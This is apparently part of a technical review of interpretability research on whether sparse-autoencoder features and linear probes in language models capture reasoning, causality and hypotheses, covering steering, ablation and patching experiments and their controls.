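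A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the candidate at more than half of the candidate's peak activation on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that peak. The search stopped after finding three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the candidate was a genuine reasoning feature.

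None of the 248 candidates tested in the main configurations passed. Another 117 candidates from Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models also failed.

One of the failed candidates, from layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, responds to the phrase "First, I need to". A false positive that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and goes on to describe crumbs and paper towels activated it as strongly as real reasoning did. To produce a false negative, Gemini reworded a passage that works out how many marbles Olivia has after finding two more. The new version begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and reaches 9 by the same addition, but the candidate barely activated. The insertion test probably missed this candidate because the phrase is longer than three tokens, the most that the test inserted in a row.

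Ma and colleagues report the results for all 20 candidates from this configuration. About half follow first-person announcements of steps. Others follow words for breaking things into parts, or linking words such as "then" and "next".

Some of the counterexamples are weaker evidence than they appear. One false positive begins "First, I need to hide before the guards come back", and its narrator then works out how to reach a ventilation shaft and open the grate. The narrator is planning, so a feature for planning should be active on this text. Ma and colleagues count it as non-reasoning because it lacks the explicit problem-solving found in their reasoning collections.

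Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. In one original passage, the writer considers where to look for recent advances in AI before answering. The paraphrase just reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a true reasoning feature could reasonably not activate on it. The marble example and many others don't have this problem, so the evidence against most of the printed candidates is still strong. But the count of zero out of 248 depends partly on what Gemini counted as reasoning. Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of the 248 verdicts. It was lowest for R1-Llama-8B on mathematics, where it was high for 14 of 20.

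### A small steering test

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with the three highest-ranked features at layer 22, adding each at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

| Feature added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

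The abstract's description of these as "minimal changes" fits only feature 578. Feature 1053 cut accuracy on the science questions by almost two thirds, to 13.6%. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

A drop like this doesn't show that feature 1053 matters for reasoning. Adding a large vector in any direction may disrupt a model, and the table doesn't include a random direction for comparison. A lack of gains is equally weak evidence that a feature is unrelated to reasoning. Ma and colleagues treat steering as an unreliable test because inserting words can improve scores on these benchmarks without changing how the model reasons.

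Ma and colleagues steered different models from Galichin and colleagues, so their results don't contradict the gains Galichin and colleagues got by steering R1-Llama-8B. Ma and colleagues did test R1-Llama-8B for sensitivity to wording, using the same SAE, but they chose their candidates by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so some of the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues labelled may never have been tested this way.

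### How far the negative result reaches

A candidate failed if a search designed to break it found a few counterexamples, however well it did on other text. A smoke alarm would fail such a test, because burnt toast can set it off and it may miss a slow fire behind a closed door. The test doesn't estimate how often a candidate would be wrong on the text a model normally reads and writes.

On the other hand, the search was usually short. Ma and colleagues give statistics for 153 of the candidates. Three quarters of these needed no more than two rounds, and only three ran to the tenth. Two rounds produce at most ten passages of each kind, which means many of the counterexamples can't have been rare accidents.

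The short excerpts, at 64 tokens or roughly 50 words, are a more serious limitation for concepts like planning and backtracking. If they come from the beginning of each reasoning text, as the cutting procedure suggests, they mostly show a model restating the question and announcing what it will do. Models rarely abandon a hypothesis that early, so features for such steps might never have entered the top 100, and phrases like "First, I need to" would dominate the candidates.

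Ma and colleagues also measured each feature by its highest activation on any token in a passage, so one strong response to a single word counts as much as activity throughout. This measure favours candidates that respond briefly to words, and it makes false positives easier to find. False negatives are harder to find, because one active token anywhere in the paraphrase is enough for the feature to count as active. The false negatives are therefore stronger evidence than the false positives.

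The candidates also changed with the source of the reasoning text, which further suggests that they follow style. In the Gemma 3 models, the mathematics collection and the general one shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. A feature for reasoning of every kind should have appeared in both lists. Features for particular kinds of reasoning might not, so the low overlap is evidence only against the candidates being features for reasoning in general.

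Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single SAE features that researchers select by contrast. They say that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and that a model might spread reasoning over many features or represent it non-linearly. Their tests would miss all three cases.

Some SAE features do seem to survive rewording. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared the features active in Gemma-3-27B on an English sentence with those active on a Russian paraphrase. The two sets overlapped, even though the sentences share no words or alphabet. The shared features probably represent what a sentence is about, which is easier to capture in one direction than how someone reasons about it. Still, the result means that not every SAE feature is sensitive to wording, so the candidates' failures need a more specific explanation.

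Some features may fail on paraphrases partly because of how the SAE chooses its active entries. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that in a Top-K SAE, a small change in scores can alter which features stay active. Suppose K = 2, and on the original text three features score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If the paraphrase changes the last two scores to 3.0 and 3.1, the second feature's activation drops from 3.1 to zero, although its score fell by only 0.1. This can't directly explain the failures in Gemma 3, whose SAEs are of another type, but any SAE with a threshold could have a similar problem. Checking a feature's score before the cut-off would show whether a paraphrase had removed the signal.

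### Separating a cue from the step it marks

Galichin and colleagues hypothesized that words like "wait" correspond to particular moments of reasoning inside the model. A feature can follow wording even if this hypothesis is correct. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "wait" often appears in a model's reasoning near a jump in the probability of the answer. Some uses come before the jump, when the model is reconsidering ("Wait, but actually ..."), and others come after it, when the model is checking or restating ("Wait, but let me double-check ..."). A feature that detects "wait" could therefore be a useful sign of a nearby jump, but it wouldn't distinguish between changing an answer and confirming one.

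To find out what a feature follows, researchers need texts in which the cue and the reasoning step occur separately. For backtracking, four invented texts would do:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | "That makes 59. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so the total is 61." | "That makes 59. But 7 × 8 is 56, which brings the total to 61." |
| No backtracking | "Wait for the green light before you cross." | "The green light means that you can cross." |

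A feature for the word would be active in the left column, and a feature for backtracking would be active in the top row. The second text still contains "but", so a good test would need many examples with different wordings.

The third possibility is that a feature follows some other property of the text, such as its formality, rather than particular words or reasoning. *PSF-Med* (2026) found an example in a medical model that answers questions about images. One SAE feature had an activation of 280 to 386 on formal questions such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" and below 50 on casual ones such as "Does this show a big heart?" The feature follows formality rather than the word "evidence", since casual questions with that word could leave its activation low and formal questions without it produced high activation. A "reasoning" feature could also pass a test with inserted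 words by following formality, because written reasoning is often more formal than ordinary text.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applied this kind of control to five types of reasoning: causal mechanisms, planning, backtracking, conditional assumptions and induction. It measured how often a feature still detects the reasoning without the cue words (cue-free recall) and how often it stays inactive when only the cue words appear (cue-only rejection). It compared ordinary SAEs, which describe the activation at one token, with SAEs that describe a longer chunk of text.

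For backtracking, the best feature of a chunk-level SAE had a cue-free recall of 66%, compared with less than 5% for two token-level SAEs. The low token-level recall supports Ma and colleagues, who also used token-level SAEs. The higher chunk-level recall suggests that part of the problem is the size of the unit. Backtracking is a relation between an earlier statement and a later one, and a passage can express it without any single token that marks it. The Temporal SAE, a different design, was the best at detecting reasoning in the original passages, so a comparison without the controls would have favoured it.

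It is less clear what the chunk-level feature represents. *Beyond Token Scale* describes it as detecting a revision in the events and decisions of a passage. Such a feature could respond to a story in which a detective drops her first suspect, whether or not the model has revised a conclusion of its own. It would then detect text about backtracking, though much better than a feature that detects the word "wait".

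One way to avoid this problem is to define backtracking without using text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that do their intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of written words. At each step, the researchers checked which possible answer the model favoured. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three consecutive steps, another later led for at least three consecutive steps, and the model finally gave the second answer.

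By this definition, 32% of the cases in one version of the model included backtracking. In 72% of those events, the model abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. In 52% of the events, it moved to the correct answer. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking, although the questions that prompt a model to change its answer may differ from the others in other ways. Researchers could use the same definition to label moments in an ordinary model's reasoning and look for features that are active at those moments whatever words the model writes.

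Passing a wording test doesn't show that the model uses a feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten SAE features that respond to particular names, and all ten were active on every paraphrase. This was probably an easy test, since a paraphrase can keep the name. But the features that responded most selectively to one name, those for Sid, Eve and Adam, had small effects on the model's behaviour, while less selective ones, such as those for Jane, Tom and Mary, had larger effects. The correlation between selectivity and causal effect across the ten features was −0.56. With so few features that could be chance, but it doesn't support the common assumption that the most selective feature has the largest effect on the model's behaviour.

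## Testing whether a candidate feature changes behaviour

A feature can respond very selectively to one name and still have little effect on what the model writes. Earlier layers determine when the feature is active, but its effect depends on whether later layers use that activity, and they may instead use something else that usually accompanies it.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example. An activation has two coordinates that always hold the same value, and the output copies the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but raising that coordinate alone would not change the output. Because the two coordinates never differ on ordinary text, a researcher can only discover this by changing one and leaving the other alone.

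### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of the candidate's direction to the activation:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and c is the strength. A negative c pushes the activation the opposite way. Ablation and patching use the same equation with c = t − a, which moves the feature from its current strength a to a target value t.

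Suppose a "hypothesis" feature has a strength of 3 on "The rash may be measles", 0.2 on "The rash is measles", and 0.5 on average over a dataset. On the first sentence, the interventions would be:

| Intervention | Target | c |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Patching in the value from "The rash is measles" | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| Steering at +6 | 9 | +6 |

Zero ablation does nothing where a feature is inactive, whereas steering changes the activation whether or not the feature is active, and can push it far beyond any value that real text produces. Steering at a strongly negative c is therefore different from ablation, although researchers often describe both as "suppressing" a feature.

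### Predicting the effect from the activity

Attribution patching, which multiplies a neuron's change in activation by a slope, can also estimate the effect of steering or ablating an SAE feature. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with the change that a linear probe implies. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language and subtracting two-digit numbers.

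When ablating a single SAE feature had any effect, the slope correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in only 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token. Many of the features were active only at earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Probes also overestimated the size of effects among features chosen for their large probe coefficients, where the median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the effect of a small steering step, depending on the model.

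In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability of following "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a standard selection score ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although that ablation changed the activation only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Better evidence comes from 28 sets of candidates, in which the slope ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times, the selection score did so three times and the probe once.

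The slope is only a local estimate, but it predicted the direction of nearly all effects when steering was as strong as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, it was wrong by more than half for most features. Some studies of reasoning features steer at twice the highest activation, so the slope can help researchers choose which features to test, but they still need to run the steering experiment. Guo and colleagues say their measure doesn't show whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

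### Controls for a steering test

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. A sound test therefore needs these comparisons:

- **Random features.** If other SAE features have the same effect, the candidate is nothing special. They should be active on the same prompts, since ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.
- **An unrelated direction of equal size.** This shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the push.
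- **Several strengths, positive and negative.** A feature may behave differently at each.
- **A check that the text stays coherent.** A behaviour can disappear just because the model has stopped writing sense.

When a researcher steers with several features at once, any comparison should match the size of their combined push. Three perpendicular directions at strength 500 add up to a push of 500 × √3, or about 866, so comparing them with one feature at 500 would make the combination look more powerful than it is.

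Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show why the last two controls matter. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B seemed to represent AI disclaimers, because the texts that activated it most contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts". They steered with it while asking questions such as "Are you sentient?":

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
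|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the label described the feature's effect. At +500, the model often claimed to be "deep in contemplation and introspection". Someone who had tested only negative strengths would have thought the label was right.

The new voice was mostly incoherent, though. At +500, the answers' vocabulary was less than half as varied as usual, and only 12 of 96 answers passed a strict test for repeated phrases and varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A less strict standard check, for very short answers and repeated words, flagged none of the answers at +500. Measuring how likely the text is under the unsteered model doesn't solve this problem, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

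A feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary stayed as varied as before. The feature's label described when it was active but did not include one of its main effects.

Nobody knows how common such mismatches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other convincing case, but steering hard enough to change Qwen's style usually made its text repetitive. Their tests concerned style, so a feature for a reasoning step might behave differently.

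### From predicting errors to correcting them

A feature that is active before wrong answers might cause them, or it might respond to hard questions without affecting the answer. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight sets of multiple-choice questions (*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, 2026). They measured the margin, which is the score of the correct answer letter minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong letter.

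SAE features at the last token of the prompt predicted errors fairly well, with an average score of 0.715 (guessing scores 0.5). Many of these features tracked the format of the question, so the researchers asked each question in several templates and answer orders, and discarded features that depended heavily on the template, the order, the correct letter or the topic. This and a few other filters cut the candidates from 81,304 to 2,205. The researchers ranked those, checked which ones pointed towards or away from the correct answer's score, and kept 55.

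They then set each feature to zero, set it to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. At the tokens of the question and the answer options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. The selected features corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random ones. Both differences are statistically clear but of little practical use, because in 41,280 interventions the selected features made 35 wrong answers right and 36 right answers wrong.

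At the last token, where features had predicted errors, the selected features moved the margin less than random ones did (0.154 compared with 0.237). Features chosen by an adapted hallucination detector moved it much more, by 1.76. But in 3,650 interventions they corrected only five answers and made nine correct answers wrong, and 95.5% of the detector's features had failed the test for dependence on format. So a feature can change the answer scores a lot without having much to do with whether the answer is right.

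Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed one feature at a time. If many features together cause the errors, changing any one of them would have little effect.

### Directions that researchers can read but not use

The direction that best predicts a property may be useless for changing it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training. Xun trained probes to predict the answer in four simple tasks, added each probe's direction to the activations, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

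The probes were almost perfect (at least 0.990 on the same scale) at every model size from training step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, adding the direction had no more effect than adding a random one. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the answers worse. It improved them only in the largest model at step 8,000, and the improvement was gone at the next step tested.

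Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The evidence that they become readable is stronger than the evidence that they become causal. Only one of the 48 comparisons succeeded, and chance alone would produce about two significant results at this cut-off, so that success means little. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found the same pattern, but more weakly.

Steering with a probe's direction may fail because the probe learns whatever separates two classes, and later layers may not use that. For a similar reason, SAE studies usually steer with the decoder's directions, which reconstruct the activation, rather than the encoder's, which detect features.

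The probes may also have been detecting a simple property of the prompt that reveals the answer. At the first training point, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores were close to chance (0.524), yet a probe already scored 0.990. If the probe was detecting such a property, it isn't surprising that later layers did not use the direction.

### How redundancy defeats ablation

Ablating a feature can also leave the model's behaviour unchanged because other features carry the same information. Suppose ten features each add 1 to a score, and the model answers "yes" when the score is above 3. Adding four of them to an unrelated prompt raises the score from 0 to 4, so the model answers "yes". Removing the same four when all ten are active leaves a score of 6, so the answer doesn't change. If those four were the only ones, removing them would lower the score to 0 and change the answer.

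Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, report a difference of this kind between two relations. Hypernymy leads from a word to a more general one (dog to animal), and hyponymy to a more specific one (dog to beagle). They trained a probe to name the relation in sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal". For each relation, they took the 256 SAE features that mattered most to the probe, then added them to sentences about unrelated words or removed them from sentences with the relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

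| | Hypernymy | Hyponymy |
|---|---|---|
| Added: rise in how often the probe names the relation | 69 points | 75 points |
| Removed: pairs for which the probe stops naming it | 35% | 41% |
| Removed: change in the probe's margin (standardised) | −0.18 | −0.94 |

Diera and Scherp infer that the model represents hypernymy redundantly across many features, so adding some of them works but removing some does little, whereas hyponymy depends on a compact set. The margins fit this account well, but the second row fits it less well because removal changed the probe's choice almost as often for hypernymy as for hyponymy. "Compact" is also relative, since both tests used 256 features. A more direct test of redundancy would be to remove more and more features until hypernymy collapsed too.

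All of these effects are on the probe's output, not on Llama's text. They are evidence of where the information is, but the model may not use it. In GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, the same interventions had weak or unstable effects.

If several features can replace one another, a researcher has to remove them together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried this with three nearly perpendicular Qwen features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Steering with any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When all three were used together, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes where the ingredients should be. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs.

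Because steering with three features gave a larger push, they also tested single pushes of about the same total size. The codes appeared in 1 of 90 outputs with one of the features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 outputs, though they damaged the text in other ways. The particular combination therefore seems to matter in Qwen. But in Llama 3.1 8B, negative steering with a single feature, using a push of matching size, did roughly as much damage as steering with three, so much of the joint effect there may come from the size of the push.

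Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are "jointly necessary" for writing text with sensible content, but negative steering can't quite show that. They chose the features because they were more active in introspective answers than in recipes. If the features are nearly inactive in a recipe, ablating them would change almost nothing, whereas steering at −500 pushes their activations to values they would never normally reach.

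### Choosing features by their effect

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Wu and colleagues, tests whether a steered model can follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall grade is the harmonic mean of the three, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall grade zero, which prevents steering from succeeding by forcing in the concept and ruining the text. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines beat SAEs, and that prompting, which means telling the model to mention the concept, worked much better than any kind of steering. Poor steering results may, however, reflect poor choices of features.

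Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result was unfair to SAEs because it relied on labels written by language models. They instead labelled features using the tags people put on their Stack Exchange posts. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active through much of the text in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They then dropped features with little estimated influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a label.

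In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, in several of the forums. Prompting still got better overall grades, although steering closed most of the gap in including the concept. Part of the improvement may come from choosing the best strength for each feature, since the original benchmark used one strength for all. The test also kept only the best 50 matches, so it shows that some features steer well but doesn't show that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a researcher might need.

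The estimate of influence on the output came from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025). According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Arad and colleagues found that features rarely score highly both for matching a concept in the input and for affecting the output. Yet when Jørgensen and Hansen left this estimate out, steering became only modestly worse. This surprised them, and it fits poorly with the gap that Guo and colleagues found between a feature's activity and its effect. The kind of concept may explain the difference. A feature that is active on text about baseball may well promote baseball words, but it is less clear that a feature active on careful reasoning would promote any particular words.

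Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. If prompting works better, someone who wants to control a model has little reason to use steering. But a successful prompt doesn't show which feature the model uses, so steering may still help isolate features even though it did worse than prompting on AxBench.

### Reading the results together

Adding and removing a candidate can give four patterns of results. The invented score that must exceed 3 can produce all four, even though every feature in it does exactly the same job. Only the number of features that exist and the number the researcher changes are different:

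| Result | How the invented score produces it | Other explanations | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding works, removing does not | Ten features exist, and the researcher changes four | The direction only promotes certain words, or drives the behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use | Remove related features together, and check more than wording |
| Removing works, adding does not | Four exist, and the researcher changes one | The behaviour also needs other inputs, or the removal did general damage | Add it where the other inputs are present, and remove a random direction of equal size |
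| Both work | Four exist, and the researcher changes all four | The candidate also serves other abilities | Measure those abilities, and reword the prompts |
| Neither works | Ten exist, and the researcher changes one | The model doesn't use the feature, or the test was at the wrong layer, token or strength | Patch the whole activation at that layer, then narrow down |

When both interventions work and the controls don't produce the same effects, a researcher has good evidence that the behaviour depends on the candidate. When neither works, patching the whole activation is informative because it also transfers every redundant copy of the feature at that layer and position. If the behaviour still doesn't change, the researcher should test another layer or token before concluding that the model has no such feature.

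## Causality and hypotheses as internal features

A feature that is active on "The storm came because the air pressure dropped" might represent the word "because", the fact that low pressure brings storms, or a step in working out what causes what. Low pressure also makes a barometer's needle fall, so falling needles and storms go together, but pushing the needle down by hand won't bring a storm. When the events in such a case are unfamiliar, a model can't get it right by recall alone. It has to use the causal structure, meaning which events affect which others and which only share a cause.

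Researchers can separate these possibilities by choosing the right texts, as with "wait" and backtracking. "The frost burst the pipe" has no causal connective, so a feature for such connectives should be inactive, while a feature for the fact that frost bursts pipes should be active. In a story about invented causes, only a feature for causal inference should track which events cause which.

### Causal questions about unfamiliar material

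Models may answer causal questions mostly by recalling facts from their training data. Chi, Li and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote multiple-choice questions about causes and effects using texts published after 1 January 2024, and the training data of all four models tested ended before then. Every model did worse on these questions than on older question sets. On the harder version, Claude 3 Opus got less than 70% right and LLaMA 2 7B about half.

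Chi and colleagues conclude that the models can retrieve causal knowledge but can't deduce new causal relationships as people do. The harder questions also include misleading causal claims, so part of the drop may come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. The models tested are also several generations old.

They also give a theoretical argument. A language model learns to predict later words from earlier ones, but text often mentions an effect before its cause, as in "The school closed because of the rain". A model could still work out the causal order internally before it writes anything. A wrong answer can therefore come from a model that never worked out the right one, or from a model that did but failed to use it. Researchers might be able to distinguish these cases by examining activations, but not from behaviour alone.

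### Reading causal direction from activations

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for models of the second kind among nine open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used CLADDER, a collection of short stories that set out causes and effects and end with a yes/no question. In 80 of the test items, the story contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, so a model has to rely on the story instead of what it learned in training.

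For each pair of events, Ding and Zhang asked the models whether the first caused the second and whether the second caused the first. They trained a linear probe to read the causal direction from the activation at the last token of the prompt, using only stories that agree with common sense. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to stories that contradict common sense. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own yes/no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but do not output it.

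However, the probe may have had an easier task than the models. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their direction label partly coincides with the format of the question, so the probe could do well without detecting anything about causes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe was already 98.8% accurate on the commonsense stories at layer 4 of 28, which seems early for the model to have worked out what a story implies. A control with arbitrary labels scored only 64% to 69%, but it was designed to detect memorised pairs of events rather than cues in the wording.

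Ding and Zhang also seem to have scored the probe and the answers on different numbers of questions. The answer scores all fit 80 questions, but the probe scored 99.4% in several models, which is impossible with 80 questions and fits 159 out of 160. The 160 would be both directions of each pair.

A model can get a low answer score without falling back on common sense. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "yes" to every question, so each scored 47.5%, the share of questions for which "yes" was right.

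### Why the answers were wrong

Ding and Zhang attribute Qwen2.5-7B's errors on yes-or-no causal questions to the answer format. The model was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether one event caused another, but 98.8% of the time when choosing between an arrow from the first event to the second and an arrow the other way. Replacing "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false", or with their Chinese equivalents, left accuracy below 40%.

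The question about arrows may just be easier. In the smoking example, the arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer whether smoking causes the disease or prevents it, so a model could answer correctly from common sense. The correct arrow was also always option A. A general preference for A can't be the whole explanation, because the model was usually wrong when option A was "Yes" and option B was "No", even though A was also the correct answer there.

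Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 11% to 79% on a stricter version of the question, which asked about a "real" cause. Ding and Zhang attribute this gain to a general rule that the examples supplied, so it isn't clear that the model already had the answer without them.

### Did an intervention repair them?

Ding and Zhang tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the causal information by removing, at layer 27, the direction along which its activations differ most between a question and its reversed version. This reduced the difference between the model's next-token probabilities for the two questions by 96.3%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

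They infer that the model uses the direction to compare the two questions. But they chose the direction along which the paired activations differ most, and they removed it at layer 27, the model's last block, where the activations lead straight to the output. Removing it there was likely to make the outputs more similar whatever the direction represented. They also tried LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear probe could use to read a label. It reduced the difference by only 21.6%, which suggests that the direction mostly carried something other than the causal label.

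They then varied the activation's strength along this direction to see whether the answers would change. Accuracy was 50% beforehand and stayed between 48.8% and 51.3%, even when the variation was large. With 80 questions, the test could have missed an effect smaller than about ten points.

Finally, they replaced the whole activation at the last token. They used 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly, and took most of the replacements from other questions that it had answered correctly:

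| Change at layer 27 | Answers corrected |
|---|---|
| The question's own activation put back | 0 of 42 |
| Average difference between the two sets added | 8 of 42 |
| Activation from a random other question | 13 of 42 |
| Activation from a matched question that the model got right | 24 of 42 |

Ding and Zhang count the 24 corrections as evidence that the activation can be enough to correct an answer. However, no later block processes the replacement activation, so it determines the answer by itself. The model in effect gives its answer to the other question, which counts as a correction whenever that answer is also right for the original question. The experiment therefore tests copying an answer and doesn't show that the model's own causal information can correct its mistakes.

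### Does one causal direction work everywhere?

If a model had a general feature for causality, a probe trained on one set of causal questions should work on others. Ding and Zhang wrote the questions in five ways, including passive, indirect and Chinese versions, and trained a separate probe on each. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, every probe was at least 96% accurate on its own version. When they tested each probe on the other four versions, average accuracy fell to 67.2%. The probe for the original wording was 95.6% accurate on a shorter wording, but the probe for the passive version was only 50% accurate on the original.

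The probes did better on new subject matter, at least in later layers. Ding and Zhang trained a probe on CLADDER's everyday events and tested it on CounterBench, a set of causal questions about invented entities. At layer 24, its accuracy was 84.4% on links between neighbouring events and 91.3% on links through an intermediate event, compared with only 50.6% and 60.6% at layer 16. They chose layer 24 after seeing the results, so its scores may be somewhat inflated. They also tested different wordings only at layer 16, where the transfer to new subject matter had mostly failed. An obvious next step would be to test whether a probe from layer 24 copes better with rewording.

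A stricter set of questions separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. In two of the six question types, the events occur together equally often, and only information about an intervention shows whether one causes the other, much like the barometer problem. Both the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's own answers were right on all 144 questions. But when Ding and Zhang left the two matched types out of the probe's training, it got only 8.3% of the questions in one of them right, while the model's answers stayed correct. The probe had therefore not found a direction that separates these cases in general, although the model could evidently tell them apart.

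Other work has looked for shared parts of the model instead of a shared direction. *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths* (2024) studied simple statements of cause and effect in GPT-2 and found that a small set of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, was consistently active across its subtasks. These heads may be shared components for processing causality, though the evidence comes only from very simple sentences in an old, small model.

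There is a stronger result for spatial relations. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) trained probes on controlled sentences about how objects are arranged. The probes also worked on more natural sentences in four languages, and steering along the probes' directions in the middle layers raised or lowered the probability of the correct token.

None of these studies isolates a general feature for causality. To do that, researchers would need to find a direction using one kind of causal story, then show that the same direction distinguishes causes from correlations in medical, mechanical and social stories with varied wording. They would also need to show that adding or removing the direction before the last few layers changes the model's answers about what an intervention would do, but not its factual recall or its use of "because".

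### Hypotheses as unspoken answers

Similar distinctions apply to hypotheses. In "Suppose that the patient has measles," the words "suppose that" introduce a hypothesis. A model may also hold "measles" as a candidate answer while it reads a list of symptoms that never names the disease, and it may represent how likely measles is compared with rubella. The model could read the phrase without holding any candidate answer, or hold a candidate without representing how likely it is.

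The best evidence concerns candidates. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model could put into words but had not yet written. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic that is much closer to the frontier than the small open models used in most of this research, although Anthropic has since released newer models.

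Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation in one layer affects what the model will write. For a small change in the activation h at token position t, they calculate the resulting change in the final-layer activation at t and at every later position t′. Averaging over positions and 1,000 texts gives one matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

They then multiply J by an activation, rescale the result, and convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final activation. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts captures a general tendency to produce a word rather than its role in one sentence.

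This gives every token its own direction in each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions can cover the whole activation space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of positively weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation accounts for less than 10% of its variation.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many different processes. The paper contrasts a deliberate plan about where to go shopping, which a person can describe, with the control of posture, which mostly goes unnoticed. The experiments below depend only on what the directions do in the model, not on whether this comparison is right.

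### Swapping one intermediate answer for another

When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

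They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it also contained some of the answer, "8".

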